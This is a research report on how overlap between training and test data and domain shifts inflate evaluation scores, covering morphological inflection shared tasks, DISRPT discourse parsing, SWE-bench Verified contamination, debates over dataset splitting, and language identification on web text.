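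The 2018 edition covered 103 languages with much the same procedure. According to the counts in Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), *The CoNLL–SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task*, the Basque data had 45 lemmas in all. Every one occurred in the large training set, so all 43 lemmas in the Basque test set had other forms in training. The same holds for Hindi, with 258 lemmas. The English training set covered 8,367 of 22,765 lemmas, which left more room for new lemmas in the test set.

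Cotterell and colleagues justified the design by comparing it to a child learning a first language, who hears only a few forms of most words and has to supply the rest. In 2017 they ran a second sub-task that held out whole inflection tables and gave the system about a fifth of each test table as a hint. It drew three systems, compared with 24 for the main sub-task.

By 2020 the best inflection system averaged over 90 percent accuracy across 90 languages, some with only a few hundred training examples, and many researchers regarded the task as essentially solved. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, suspected that overlap explained part of this accuracy. They split the 2020 data again, this time by lemma, so that all forms of a word were in the same set.

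Their example is the German noun *Kind* (child), whose plural is *Kinder* and whose dative plural is *Kindern*. Suppose a test item consists of *Kind* and the features "dative, plural". Under the original split, the training data may well contain *Kinder*. German adds *-n* in the dative plural very regularly, so a system that has stored *Kinder* only has to add that ending. Under the split by lemma, the training data contain no form of *Kind*, and the system has to infer the plural from other nouns. These follow different patterns: *Rind* (a head of cattle) becomes *Rinder*, while *Wind* becomes *Winde*. A system that follows the pattern of *Wind* would produce the incorrect form *Kinden*.

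Goldman and colleagues retrained three of the four top-ranked systems from 2020 and their own simple network, the LSTM in the table. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct forms, macro-averaged over the 90 languages.

| System | Original split | Split by lemma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin-02 | 90 | 76 | 14 |
| CULing | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Transformer baseline | 90 | 53 | 37 |
| LSTM | 85 | 39 | 46 |
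| Average | 88 | 58 | 30 |

A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop, because the new training sets were on average only 3.5 percent smaller. Two systems that had tied at 90 percent under the original split scored 23 points apart under the new one.

The loss varied widely across languages. It reached 95 points for some systems on some languages with little training data, and the macro-average gives each of those languages as much weight as German. For well-resourced languages, Goldman and colleagues report a loss of about 10 points on average in their abstract but up to 10 points in their introduction, and they found that no system lost much where there were 40,000 or more training examples. Presumably a system trained on thousands of nouns can inflect a new one fairly well, while one trained on thirty has mostly memorized them. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021), named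 after the test in which English speakers supply the plural of the invented noun "wug", also found that lemmas shared between the training and test data had hidden how hard inflection is.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the spelling of *Kind* doesn't determine its plural, and a person who had never seen the word could get it wrong too. The original split also suits some uses, such as filling gaps in half-complete inflection tables. Goldman and colleagues argue that the more usual aim is to inflect words the tables don't cover, and for that aim 58 percent is a much better estimate than 88.

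### New words and new grammatical categories

In 2021 the SIGMORPHON–UniMorph organisers reported separate scores for lemmas that did and did not occur in training. In *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) also controlled overlap in feature sets. If the training data contain "eat, present participle, eating" and "run, past, ran", then the test item "eat, past" combines a known lemma with a known feature set. "See, past" has a new lemma, "run, infinitive" has a new feature set, and in "go, present, third person singular" both are new.

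In the 2018 results, accuracy followed feature overlap closely. With 100 training examples, 39.6 percent of the Turkish test items had a feature set that occurred in training, and the best system got 39.5 percent right. Azeri, a close relative with very similar inflection, had 71 percent overlap and a best score of 65 percent. Yet Turkish builds its forms so regularly that new combinations are often predictable. From *guakamoleleri* (accusative plural of "guacamole") and the possessive forms *guakamolelerini* and *guakamolelerine* (accusative and dative plural), a student can work out that the plain dative plural is *guakamolelere*. Kodner and colleagues consider this a fair homework problem for an undergraduate.

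The organisers of the 2022 task withheld some feature sets from training and drew half of the test items from those sets. The task covered 33 languages, with up to 7,000 training examples each. The table gives the macro-averaged accuracy, in percent, of the two best systems and the organisers' transformer baseline, each trained on the larger training set.

| System | Overall | Nothing new | New lemma | New features | Both new |
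|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 71.3 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 50.6 | 66.2 |
| CLUZH | 67.9 | 91.0 | 87.2 | 41.4 | 60.3 |
| Transformer baseline | 62.4 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 42.2 | 55.6 |

No system averaged above 72 percent, whereas in 2021 every system had scored over 90 percent on most languages. Much of that fall comes from filling half of the test set with withheld feature sets. A uniform sample would have made feature overlap nearly complete, which Kodner and colleagues rightly call unnatural, since many forms are rare in real text. Still, the organisers chose the one-half share, and it does not estimate how often a system in use would meet a new category. The table also shows that systems did worse when only the features were new than when the lemma was new as well. The organisers could not explain this, but they suspect a side effect of how they divided the data.

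The transformer baseline lost only 3 points on new lemmas in 2022, but a baseline of the same general design lost 37 points when Goldman and colleagues split the data by lemma. The most likely reason is that the datasets differed in how much overlap there was to remove. In the 2020 data, about 70 percent of all forms went into training, so training usually included many other forms of a test word's lemma. In the sparser 2022 data, a "known" lemma may have appeared in training only once, and a single form such as the genitive *Kindes* does not indicate the plural. The languages also differed. If the amount of overlap is the reason, the inflation depends heavily on the number of related items, and recording only whether overlap exists misses most of the effect.

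*Morphological Inflection* (2023) argues that systems in use need to handle both new lemmas and new feature sets, because most words appear in only a few of their forms. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023) split the data by lemma for all 26 languages.

### One newspaper in two corpora

Two datasets can each have a clean split and still overlap with each other. This happened in DISRPT, a series of shared tasks on discourse, the relations between the clauses and sentences of a text, such as one giving the reason for another. Two of its English datasets, the Penn Discourse Treebank and the RST Discourse Treebank, contain Wall Street Journal articles from the same years. Separate research groups labelled them using different theories of discourse, and each dataset has its own training and test split. An article in the test set of one could therefore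 be in the training set of the other.

In earlier editions of the DISRPT shared task, many teams trained a separate model for each dataset, so the shared articles did little harm. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) required each team to use one model per task for all 39 datasets. It also replaced the 191 relation labels of 2023, few of which were shared between theories, with a common set of 17. A model trained on all the datasets might now learn from one corpus that one clause in an article gives the cause of another, then meet the same pair of clauses, with the same label, in the other corpus's test set.

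The organisers rebuilt the Penn Discourse Treebank split to follow that of the RST corpus, and assigned the remaining articles partly by older conventions. They put sections 21 and 22, which earlier studies had used for testing, in the test set and sections 00 and 24 in the development set.

| Part | 2023 split | 2025 split |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,992 articles, 1,061,229 tokens | 1,805 articles, 961,757 tokens |
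| Development | 79 articles, 39,768 tokens | 177 articles, 96,068 tokens |
| Test | 91 articles, 55,660 tokens | 180 articles, 98,832 tokens |

The repair removed 187 articles, about 9 percent, from the training set and roughly doubled the test set, which makes the score more precise. It also limits comparison with results from earlier years. The test is still in-domain because its articles come from the same newspaper and period as the training articles.

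### Test questions in the pretraining data

Braud and colleagues could fix the overlap in their data because both corpora had a known list of articles. Pretraining data for large language models rarely comes with such a list. Developers collect much of it from the public web, where many test sets and their answers are also available.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI models can fix software. Each of its 500 tasks is built from a problem that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research institute runs the benchmark without network access or any record of changes made to the code after the report. This stops a model from looking up the human fix during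 the test, but not from recalling one it saw in pretraining. Brand and Denain, reviewing the benchmark for Epoch AI, rated its contamination risk as high.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set, which it had released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI used another model to question each of them about every task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out details that the questions had not supplied. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

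OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, usually tests that rejected correct fixes. One test required a function named *get_annotation*, which the problem description never mentions. Such faults lower the score of a model that works from the description, but one that has memorized the original fix may still pass. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

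The number of points the leaked fixes added is unknown. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on problems that were in their training data, but gives no figure. Its probe found stored answers for some tasks, but can't rule them out for others, since a model may fail to reproduce a fix on request and still write it when given the code.

Calling a test of a pretrained model "out-of-domain" is hard to justify. A test can meet the definition because the developer did no task-specific training on a given project, even though the pretraining data may have contained the project's code, the fix, the release notes and web pages discussing the benchmark. In one task that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, GPT-5.2 used a parameter that the description did not call for and wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added in a later version of the software, although nothing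 in the task suggested this. Better evidence that a test is new to a model is that experts wrote the tasks privately or that the tasks postdate the training data. SWE-bench Pro, the public replacement that OpenAI recommended, also showed some leakage, but less of it, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Standard, random and adversarial splits

Researchers have disputed how to divide a dataset since 2019. The usual practice was a standard split, one fixed division that every researcher uses. For part-of-speech tagging of the Wall Street Journal, sections 00 to 18 are for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, worried that after two decades researchers had fitted their taggers to the quirks of the test sections. They retrained six published taggers on the standard split and on twenty random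 ones. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS on the standard split, but on only one of the twenty random splits. They recommended comparing systems on many random splits, and Szymański and Gorman (2020) later extended the idea to repeated splits of several datasets at once.

Gorman and Bedrick also noticed that taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits, and they suspected overlap between the training and test data. Their random splits shuffled individual sentences, which spreads an article's vocabulary over both sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and once in the test set, and shuffling sentences makes such uneven counts far less likely. Random splits therefore protect against fitting systems to one test set, but they put related sentences in both the training and test data.

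Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* with experiments on seven English tasks. Besides standard and random splits, they built adversarial splits, which make the test set as different from the training set as possible. Their method picks a random item and puts its nearest neighbours into the test set, so that the test items form a cluster away from most of the training data. They compared the estimates from each kind of split with results on newly sampled text from similar sources, such as later tweets or another news agency.

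Random splits overestimated performance in all seven tasks. On one, detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, a BERT-based system made 81 percent fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but 45 percent fewer on new samples. Even adversarial splits overestimated performance in four of the seven tasks. Some of the new samples came from what this report defines as a different domain. The tagger's new text, for example, was from the Chinese news agency Xinhua instead of the Wall Street Journal. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators may also have contributed to the tagger's drop in performance.

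In the other three tasks, adversarial splits were too harsh. On these splits, a system that predicted the emoji in a tweet did slightly worse than random guessing, but on the next day's tweets it did modestly better than random guessing. Liu and Dorr (2024) raised the same objection in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, using data from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. They trained four kinds of model to cut words into meaningful parts, as in *avocado + s*. For each language they set aside new test words and split the remaining words at random or adversarially. When they chose the new words at random, scores from random splits matched scores on the new words almost exactly. Scores from adversarial splits were 3 to 8 F1 points too low, and the models trained on those splits were also slightly worse.

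That outcome was close to guaranteed, because new words chosen at random from the same word list amount to another random split. When Liu and Dorr chose the new words adversarially, random splits overstated F1 by 15 points on average and adversarial splits by 9. They wanted new words from a different domain but could not find such data for these languages. Their most useful evidence for random splits is that the order of the four models on the held-out words matched their order on the new words a little more often than it did after adversarial splits. With random new words, the orders matched in 91.5 percent of cases after random splits and 90.3 percent after adversarial splits. With adversarial new words, the figures were 78.7 and 75.8 percent.

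The disagreement is largely about which new data a score should predict. A random split predicts accuracy on more items like those already collected, including close relatives of the training items. A split by lemma, document or author predicts accuracy on new lemmas, documents or authors, and users can judge whether they need that. An adversarial split is harder to interpret, because the test set farthest from the training data may not resemble anything users will submit. It is useful for finding weaknesses, but Søgaard and colleagues prefer independent test sets and recommend adversarial splits only when those are unavailable. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, also concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

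The drop in accuracy on an adversarial split also depends on how the split is made. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset, tests one classifier on a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents. The classifier's accuracy is 98 percent on a random split and ranges from 59 to 91 percent on five adversarial splits.

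## Parsing and discourse analysis: shared tasks that tested other domains

Competition organisers can avoid the argument over how to split the data by taking a second test set from another source. Parsing competitions did this in 2007, 2009 and 2012, and a discourse competition did it for six datasets in 2025. How much scores fell on the second test set depended heavily on what the systems had to predict.

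A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "Maria sold the car because it needed repairs", "Maria" depends on "sold" as its subject, "car" depends on "sold" as its object, and "the" depends on "car". The usual measure of accuracy, the labelled attachment score, is the percentage of words that the parser links to the right word with the right label. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom. In the same example, Maria is the seller and the car is the thing sold, and they keep those roles in "The car was sold by Maria", although the grammatical subject has changed.

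The discourse competition had three tasks. Segmentation cuts a text into units, roughly clauses, such as "Maria sold the car" and "because it needed repairs". Connective detection finds the words that signal a link, here "because". Relation classification names the link between two units, here an explanation, and is harder when the writer leaves out the connective, as in "Maria sold the car. It needed repairs."

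### Parsers away from the newspaper

The 2007 competition at CoNLL, the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning, included a track in which teams trained parsers on English newspaper text and the organisers tested them on abstracts of chemistry papers. The best parser got 81.06 percent of links between words right, compared with about 89 percent for the best English parsers on held-out newspaper text in the same competition.

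Mark Dredze and colleagues, who competed in that track, concluded from their errors that differences in annotation guidelines were a main source of the loss. The annotators of the chemistry abstracts followed different conventions about which word depends on which, so a parser that faithfully applied the newspaper's conventions lost points. The hate-speech detectors had a similar problem, because their datasets differed on whether a crude insult counts. Dredze and colleagues also pointed out that no team improved much on a standard baseline, as one would expect if much of the loss came from conventions the teams had no way to learn.

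The 2012 SANCL competition, "Parsing the Web", had a similar result. The best systems scored between 80 and 84 percent on informal web text, far below what parsers reached on newswire.

CoNLL 2009 seems to be an exception. Teams labelled semantic roles in seven languages, using either their own parses or ones the organisers supplied. The organisers added out-of-domain test sets for Czech, English and German, and teams submitted results on these sets for 17 of the 20 systems. Hajič, Ciaramita and colleagues (2009) call the out-of-domain results "quite close" to the in-domain ones in their overview, *The CoNLL-2009 Shared Task*. The overview's tables cover only the in-domain test sets, but its account of how the organisers built and scored the data suggests several reasons why the results could have been close.

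The Czech test involved only a mild change of domain. The training data came from Czech newspapers and magazines, and the out-of-domain test set from a Czech translation of Wall Street Journal articles, so both were journalism. In the in-domain test set, 7.98 percent of word forms did not occur in the training data, compared with 8.62 percent in the out-of-domain set. The out-of-domain set was also fairly small, with 1,184 sentences against 4,213 in-domain, according to the *Czech README* (2009) that the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes with the corpus.

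The scoring also left out some of the hardest Czech items. Systems had to assign each predicate (a word that takes arguments, such as "sold") a sense from a lexicon. The out-of-domain text contained predicates that the original lexicon lacked, so its annotators needed an extended one. The organisers didn't distribute the extension. They removed the predicate mark from the words it added, and the scorer ignored those words. A system is more likely to get a verb's arguments wrong if the verb wasn't in its training data, so this choice removed part of the accuracy loss that the test was meant to measure.

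Much of the Czech semantic score probably depended little on domain. The scorer counts one link for each predicate's sense and one for each of its arguments. Czech predicates had 0.88 arguments on average, so sense labels made up 53 percent of all scored links (1/1.88), compared with 31 percent in English. Where a Czech word had no entry in the lexicon's system of senses, the correct "sense" was the word's dictionary form, which a tagger can supply quite reliably in either domain. Such words must have been common, because the Czech data treated 63.5 percent of all words as predicates, compared with 18.7 percent in English. For teams that did their own parsing, the main score averaged syntax and semantics with equal weight, so a large loss in one could look modest in the total.

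The out-of-domain tests for English and German were harder. The English set came from the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961 in many genres, and 3.76 percent of its word forms were unknown, compared with 1.58 percent in-domain. The German set came from European Parliament proceedings, and its original compilers had chosen sentences to cover as many predicates as possible, including many rare ones. Later semantic role labeling systems scored about 10 points lower on German than on English in-domain, and the gap was wider out-of-domain. The remark in the overview is therefore most believable for Czech, where the new texts resembled the old ones and the scorer skipped the new predicates.

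### Six discourse corpora without training data

The 2025 DISRPT shared task covered 39 datasets in 16 languages. Each team used a single model, limited to 4 billion parameters, for all of them. The organisers had to repair an overlap between two corpora of Wall Street Journal articles. Six of the datasets had no training set, and Braud and colleagues label these out-of-domain. Two of the six contain the same 26 English documents from the GENTLE collection, annotated under different theories of discourse. GENTLE's genres include medical notes, legal texts, poetry and esports commentary. Three more consist of TED talks in English, Portuguese and Turkish, and the sixth, CovDTB, contains abstracts of scientific papers on COVID-19.

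In relation classification, systems give each pair of units one of the 17 common labels, such as cause, contrast or purpose, and are scored on accuracy. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, DeDisCo, from Georgetown University. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model, after removing one of its layers to meet the size limit. The team included organisers of the competition and annotators of some datasets, but other organisers independently retrained the system and produced the scores below.

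The table pairs each test-only dataset with the training corpus closest to it in language and annotation framework. The organisers report the scores, but the pairings were made for this report.

| Framework | Corpus with training data | Accuracy | Test-only corpus | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRST | GUM (English, many genres) | 76.50 | GENTLE | 68.30 | 8.2 |
| PDTB | GUM (English, many genres) | 73.48 | GENTLE | 67.30 | 6.2 |
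| PDTB | Penn Discourse Treebank (English news) | 83.54 | English TED talks | 68.95 | 14.6 |
| Dependency | SciDTB (English scientific abstracts) | 84.29 | CovDTB | 71.46 | 12.8 |
| PDTB | CRPC (Portuguese, several genres) | 78.61 | Portuguese TED talks | 70.33 | 8.3 |
| PDTB | TDB (Turkish, many genres) | 68.65 | Turkish TED talks | 58.68 | 10.0 |
| Mean | | 77.5 | | 67.5 | 10.0 |

In the eRST discourse framework, annotators build a tree over the whole text and may add further links. The PDTB style, named after the Penn Discourse Treebank, labels links between pairs of units without building a tree. The dependency style links discourse units much as a dependency parser links words.

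DeDisCo lost accuracy in every pair, by 10 points on average. It had trained on all the training corpora together, so training on a single newspaper cannot explain the loss. GENTLE's documents come from genres outside GUM, but GENTLE was modelled on GUM, so differences in annotation contribute least to the loss in the two comparisons between them.

DeDisCo averages 67.5 percent on the six datasets without training data, 10.0 points below its 77.5 percent average on the training corpora they pair with. Its average across all 32 datasets with training data is 71.9 percent, so a comparison with that figure shows a loss of only 4.4 points. The 32 include several small corpora in languages with little data, on which DeDisCo did poorly in-domain: 50.1 percent on Basque, 56.1 on Czech, 59.3 on Persian and 59.9 on Nigerian Pidgin. The Czech training set has 978 labelled relations, while the Penn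 Discourse Treebank has 39,524. None of these four languages has a test-only dataset, and four of the six test-only sets are in English, so the comparison with all 32 mixes different languages and kinds of text, such as English talks and Basque medical texts.

The results also depend on which corpora are paired. The table pairs the English TED talks with the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) because, as Ju and colleagues note, the TED datasets closely follow its recent versions. But GUM also has a PDTB-style version, and it contains spoken genres. Pairing the English TED talks with GUM instead would reduce the English TED loss from 14.6 points to 4.5, and the mean over the six pairs would be 8.3. The CovDTB pair is also open to question, because Ju and colleagues describe CovDTB as the one test-only dataset without a related training corpus, though SciDTB also consists of scientific abstracts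 and uses the same framework.

Some of the individual losses are quite uncertain. The Turkish test sets have 421 and 363 relations, which by Miller's formula gives standard errors of 2.3 and 2.6 points, so a 95 percent interval for the 10-point loss runs from about 3 to 17 points. Even this interval is too narrow, because each TED test set contains only four talks and relations from the same talk are not independent. The TED corpus is also parallel, with the same talks in several languages, so the three TED losses do not come from three separate samples of speakers.

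Retraining also changes the scores. In the run that Ju and colleagues report themselves, the Turkish loss was 4.9 points and the mean loss over the six pairs was 8.8. The scores on the training corpora changed most between runs. Turkish TDB scored 64.1 in one run and 68.7 in the other, while the Turkish TED score barely changed.

The average loss is steadier than the losses on single pairs. On the same six pairs, the other four systems lost between 8.4 and 9.5 points on average. Scores fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons across all five systems. The exception was the lowest-ranked system, which scored 0.7 points higher on the Turkish talks than on the Turkish corpus it had trained on. A loss of 8 to 10 points therefore seems a fair estimate for this task, at least for multilingual models of this size.

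### What the systems carried over from training

Experiments by Ju and colleagues suggest where some of the CovDTB loss comes from. Besides the two units of text, DeDisCo's prompt gives the language, the corpus name, the direction of the relation, the sentences around the units, the units' positions in the document, the distance between them, and whether the same speaker produced both. The researchers retrained the system several times, each time leaving out one kind of information.

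Leaving out information about position, distance and speaker barely changed accuracy on SciDTB, from 83.7 to 83.9 percent, but raised it from 68.2 to 73.2 percent on CovDTB. Without the surrounding sentences, the system lost 2.6 points on SciDTB and gained 2.8 on CovDTB. Ju and colleagues suspect that the position, distance and speaker information was counterproductive noise for CovDTB, which had no training data of its own. This information may also have acted as a mild shortcut, since a unit's position in an abstract may help predict its relation in abstracts like those the system trained on, but mislead the system in abstracts organized differently.

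These are single runs, and two runs of the full system differed by 3.3 points on CovDTB, so a 5-point effect is only suggestive. Results from a second model, which the team built on the encoder of the multilingual model mT5, point in the same direction. It scored 7 points lower than DeDisCo on average over all datasets but almost 5 points higher on CovDTB. Its score dropped by only 6.5 points from SciDTB to CovDTB, compared with 15.5 points for DeDisCo in the same set of experiments.

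Annotation probably explains another part of the loss. Ju and colleagues warn that corpora may still use the shared labels in subtly different ways. Different research groups built SciDTB and CovDTB, and a model trained only on SciDTB can't learn the annotation habits of the group that built CovDTB. Relations also occur at different rates in different genres. Question-answer relations, for example, occur almost only in dialogue. DeDisCo tends to over-predict common relations such as elaboration, and this is more apparent in genres where those relations are less common.

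The TED talks are not an entirely new genre either, because the training data included a Chinese corpus of TED talks with more than 10,000 labelled relations. The organisers do not report whether any talks in the three test-only sets also appear in Chinese in the training data. If some do, the TED losses would be slightly too low.

### Segmentation held up, connectives did not always

Finding discourse units was much less sensitive to domain than labelling the relations between them. Two of the test-only datasets, GENTLE and CovDTB, have a segmentation task. The winning system, DiscUT from the MELODI team, had an F1 of 94.1 on GENTLE, against 93.7 on GUM, and 92.6 on CovDTB, against 95.3 on SciDTB. The two other systems' scores fell by between 1.5 and 4.3 points.

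These scores come from a track in which the organisers supplied the sentence boundaries. Since most sentences begin a new unit, the boundaries reveal where many units start, and a user with raw text doesn't have them. In the second track, where systems had to find sentences themselves, DiscUT scored 91.3 on GUM and 87.7 on GENTLE, a loss of 3.7 points. SeCoRel, which split sentences by handwritten rules and had the best average score in this track, lost 8.9 points, from 91.8 on GUM to 82.9 on GENTLE. It missed a quarter of GENTLE's units. Rules written for ordinary prose may well fail on poems and medical notes. A segmenter can thus look robust because the test supplies the sentence boundaries, and finding those is the part of the job that varies most between domains.

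Connective detection scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher on the test-only corpora. The table gives the F1 of the two best systems in the track with sentence boundaries, first on the corpus with training data and then on the test-only corpus, paired as before.

| Corpora | DiscUT | HITS |
|---|---|---|
| GUM, then GENTLE | 86.4, then 87.4 | 81.1, then 81.6 |
| Penn Discourse Treebank, then English TED | 93.8, then 78.6 | 85.8, then 77.6 |
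| CRPC, then Portuguese TED | 80.3, then 84.0 | 63.8, then 78.9 |
| TDB, then Turkish TED | 93.6, then 66.8 | 79.5, then 86.4 |

In the Portuguese and GENTLE comparisons, DiscUT and HITS both scored higher on the corpus without training data. On Turkish, DiscUT's score fell by 27 points while HITS's rose by 7. A third system, SeCoRel, scored 32 points lower on the Turkish talks.

DiscUT's score fell on the Turkish talks almost entirely because it missed nearly half of the connectives. Its recall dropped from 95.2 percent on TDB to 52.2 percent, while its precision rose slightly to 92.8 percent.

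The dataset sizes in the overview suggest a reason. TDB has 8,748 annotated connectives in about 496,000 words and punctuation marks, or 1.8 per hundred, while the Turkish TED set has 6.1 per hundred. Speakers may use more connectives than writers, but the rate is more than three times as high, so the annotators of the talks probably also marked kinds of expression that TDB's annotators did not. In English, the rate is 2.2 per hundred in the Penn Discourse Treebank and 4.2 in the talks, and DiscUT lost 15 points there. The rates are closer in the Portuguese pair (2.8 and 3.7) and in GUM and GENTLE (3.2 and 2.6), and DiscUT lost nothing in either pair.

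If this explanation is right, DiscUT was following TDB's conventions. Its input includes features for the language and the framework, and TDB was the only training corpus that was both Turkish and PDTB-style, so these features would have led it to treat the talks like TDB text. HITS, which combined three multilingual models, had learned TDB less thoroughly and may have relied more on its training on other languages. Its score of 86.4 shows at least that a system could recognise most of the connectives in the talks without any Turkish talks in its training data. The 27-point fall thus mostly shows the effect of fitting a system to one group's definition of a connective and testing it on another's, and is poor evidence that Turkish speech is hard to analyse.

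### English discourse parsers across genres

DISRPT cannot separate a change of genre from a change of annotators, because each corpus has its own annotators. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) came closer to separating the two for English. It studied full discourse parsing in the RST framework, where a system must join the units of a text into one tree, decide which unit in each pair is more important (the nucleus), and label the relations.

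The standard benchmark for this task is the RST Discourse Treebank, which consists of Wall Street Journal articles from 1989. The best parsers had come close to human performance on it. The parser that Liu and Zeldes used most scored 76.5 on span, which measures whether a parser identifies the right groups of units, and agreement between human annotators is 78.7. For nuclearity, which concerns the importance of units, the figures are 65.9 and 66.8. Other researchers had already begun to produce large collections of text with automatic discourse trees, assuming that the parsers were reliable on other kinds of text.

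The second corpus in the study was GUM, which at the time covered 12 genres, including travel guides, fiction, interviews, Reddit discussions and video blogs. The two corpora are similar in size, at about 203,000 and 181,000 words, and their annotators followed the same rules for dividing a text into units. The corpora use somewhat different relation labels, so Liu and Zeldes left relations out of the cross-corpus comparison. They trained two kinds of parser on each corpus, one that builds the tree from the smallest units up and one that splits the text from the top down, and tested every parser on both corpora. The table gives averages over five runs of the bottom-up parser.

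| Trained on | Tested on | Span | Nuclearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Wall Street Journal | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| Wall Street Journal | GUM, news only | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Wall Street Journal | GUM, all genres | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| GUM | GUM, all genres | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| GUM | Wall Street Journal | 72.7 | 57.4 |

The newspaper parser lost 11 points on span and 16 on nuclearity when tested on GUM. About half of that loss appeared even on GUM's news articles, which are closest to its training data. The top-down parser lost 10 and 14 points, so parser design made little difference. The GUM parser, by contrast, scored slightly higher on the Wall Street Journal than on its own test set because the newspaper articles are easier to parse. On those articles, it was still about 4 points behind the newspaper parser on span and 8 on nuclearity.

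A segmentation test in the same study is consistent with the DISRPT results. A segmenter trained on the newspaper scored 94.9 on the newspaper and 89.9 on GUM, while one trained on GUM scored 92.9 on GUM and 91.0 on the newspaper. Liu and Zeldes suggest that segmentation carries over better because it resembles finding clause boundaries, which depends more on grammar than on subject matter.

Accuracy fell most on finding the central unit, the single unit that the rest of a text supports. In the newspaper articles, a parser trained last on the newspaper found it 84 percent of the time. On GUM, the newspaper parser found it in one document out of 24, and the GUM parser in nine. Newspaper reports usually put their main point at the beginning, so a parser could do well on them by choosing an early unit, but that method would fail on an interview or a story. Liu and Zeldes did not test this explanation,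 but it would account for a drop this large.

They then kept the annotation scheme constant. For each of GUM's eight larger genres, they trained a parser on the rest of the corpus and compared it with a parser trained on every genre. Relation scores fell by 3.2 points on average, much less than the losses between corpora, but the results varied widely. Scores fell by 9.9 points on how-to guides, 8.0 on biographies and 1.2 on interviews, and rose by 2.2 on news. Each genre's score comes from only four documents, and removing a genre also shrinks the training set, so the individual figures are rough. They do suggest that scores fall little on a held-out genre if the training data contain something similar, as they do for interviews, and a lot if they don't.

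The word "until" changes its meaning between newspapers and how-to guides. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, it signals a relation of time in 85 percent of the cases where it links two units, and a condition in 10 percent. The how-to guides use it for conditions, as in "Don't use a joke until you're completely comfortable with it." The parser trained without how-to guides labelled this and similar cases as circumstances of the action, and more newspaper text would have reinforced the mistake. Accuracy fell less for relations with clear markers that keep the same meaning across genres. In tests on held-out genres, the parser correctly labelled 86 percent of purposes, which English often marks with "in order to", but only 31 percent of restatements, which have no regular marker.

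Liu and Zeldes also asked whether it is better to annotate a lot of text from a few genres or a little from many. They built three training sets of about 5,710 units each. One contained academic writing, biographies and news, another contained fiction, interviews and how-to guides, and the last contained all six genres with about half as much of each. They tested all the parsers on six other genres. The relation scores, averaged over those genres, were 38.0 and 38.4 for the two sets with three genres and 40.0 for the set with six. The advantage is small but statistically significant, and it required no extra annotation. Each training set was only about a quarter of GUM, and Liu and Zeldes leave open whether the advantage would grow or shrink with more data.

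Testing only on newspaper text would have hidden the value of training on other genres. When Liu and Zeldes added GUM to the newspaper parser's training in five ways, its scores on the Wall Street Journal changed by no more than about a point. The best variant gained 0.3 points on nuclearity. A team that chose its training data by Wall Street Journal scores would have no reason to annotate interviews or how-to guides, although a parser trained only on the newspaper does far worse on them.

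## Language identification: high test scores and poor results on web text

A language identification program reads a sentence or line of text and labels it with one language from a fixed list, such as Danish or Yoruba. In 2005 the computer scientist Paul McNamee called the task a solved problem suitable for undergraduate teaching, and test scores since then have mostly supported that view. On web text, however, these programs have lost far more than the 10 points or so that discourse parsers lost outside the newspaper they were trained on.

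Language model developers take much of their training text from the web, where most pages carry no language label, so they depend on language identification programs. To collect Yoruba text, a developer runs an identifier over billions of pages and keeps whatever it labels Yoruba. According to *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026), the two largest multilingual collections built this way are FineWeb 2, which uses an identifier called GlotLID, and HPLT 3.0, which uses one called OpenLID.

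Both identifiers use fastText, a simple classifier. It breaks a text into words and short sequences of letters (character n-grams), looks up a list of learned numbers for each one, and adds the lists together. A final layer turns the sum into a score for each language, and the program outputs the one with the highest score. For example, the sequence "ção" raises the score for Portuguese whatever the text is about.

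### A web crawl in hundreds of languages

*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt at Google to collect web text in a thousand languages. The team trained n-gram classifiers on Wikipedia, on websites whose language they knew, and on sentences they had asked native speakers to write, and gave every language the same weight. On held-out data, a model for 212 languages had a mean F1 of 96.1 percent. A model for 1,629 languages had a mean of 90.4 percent and a median of 97.9 percent.

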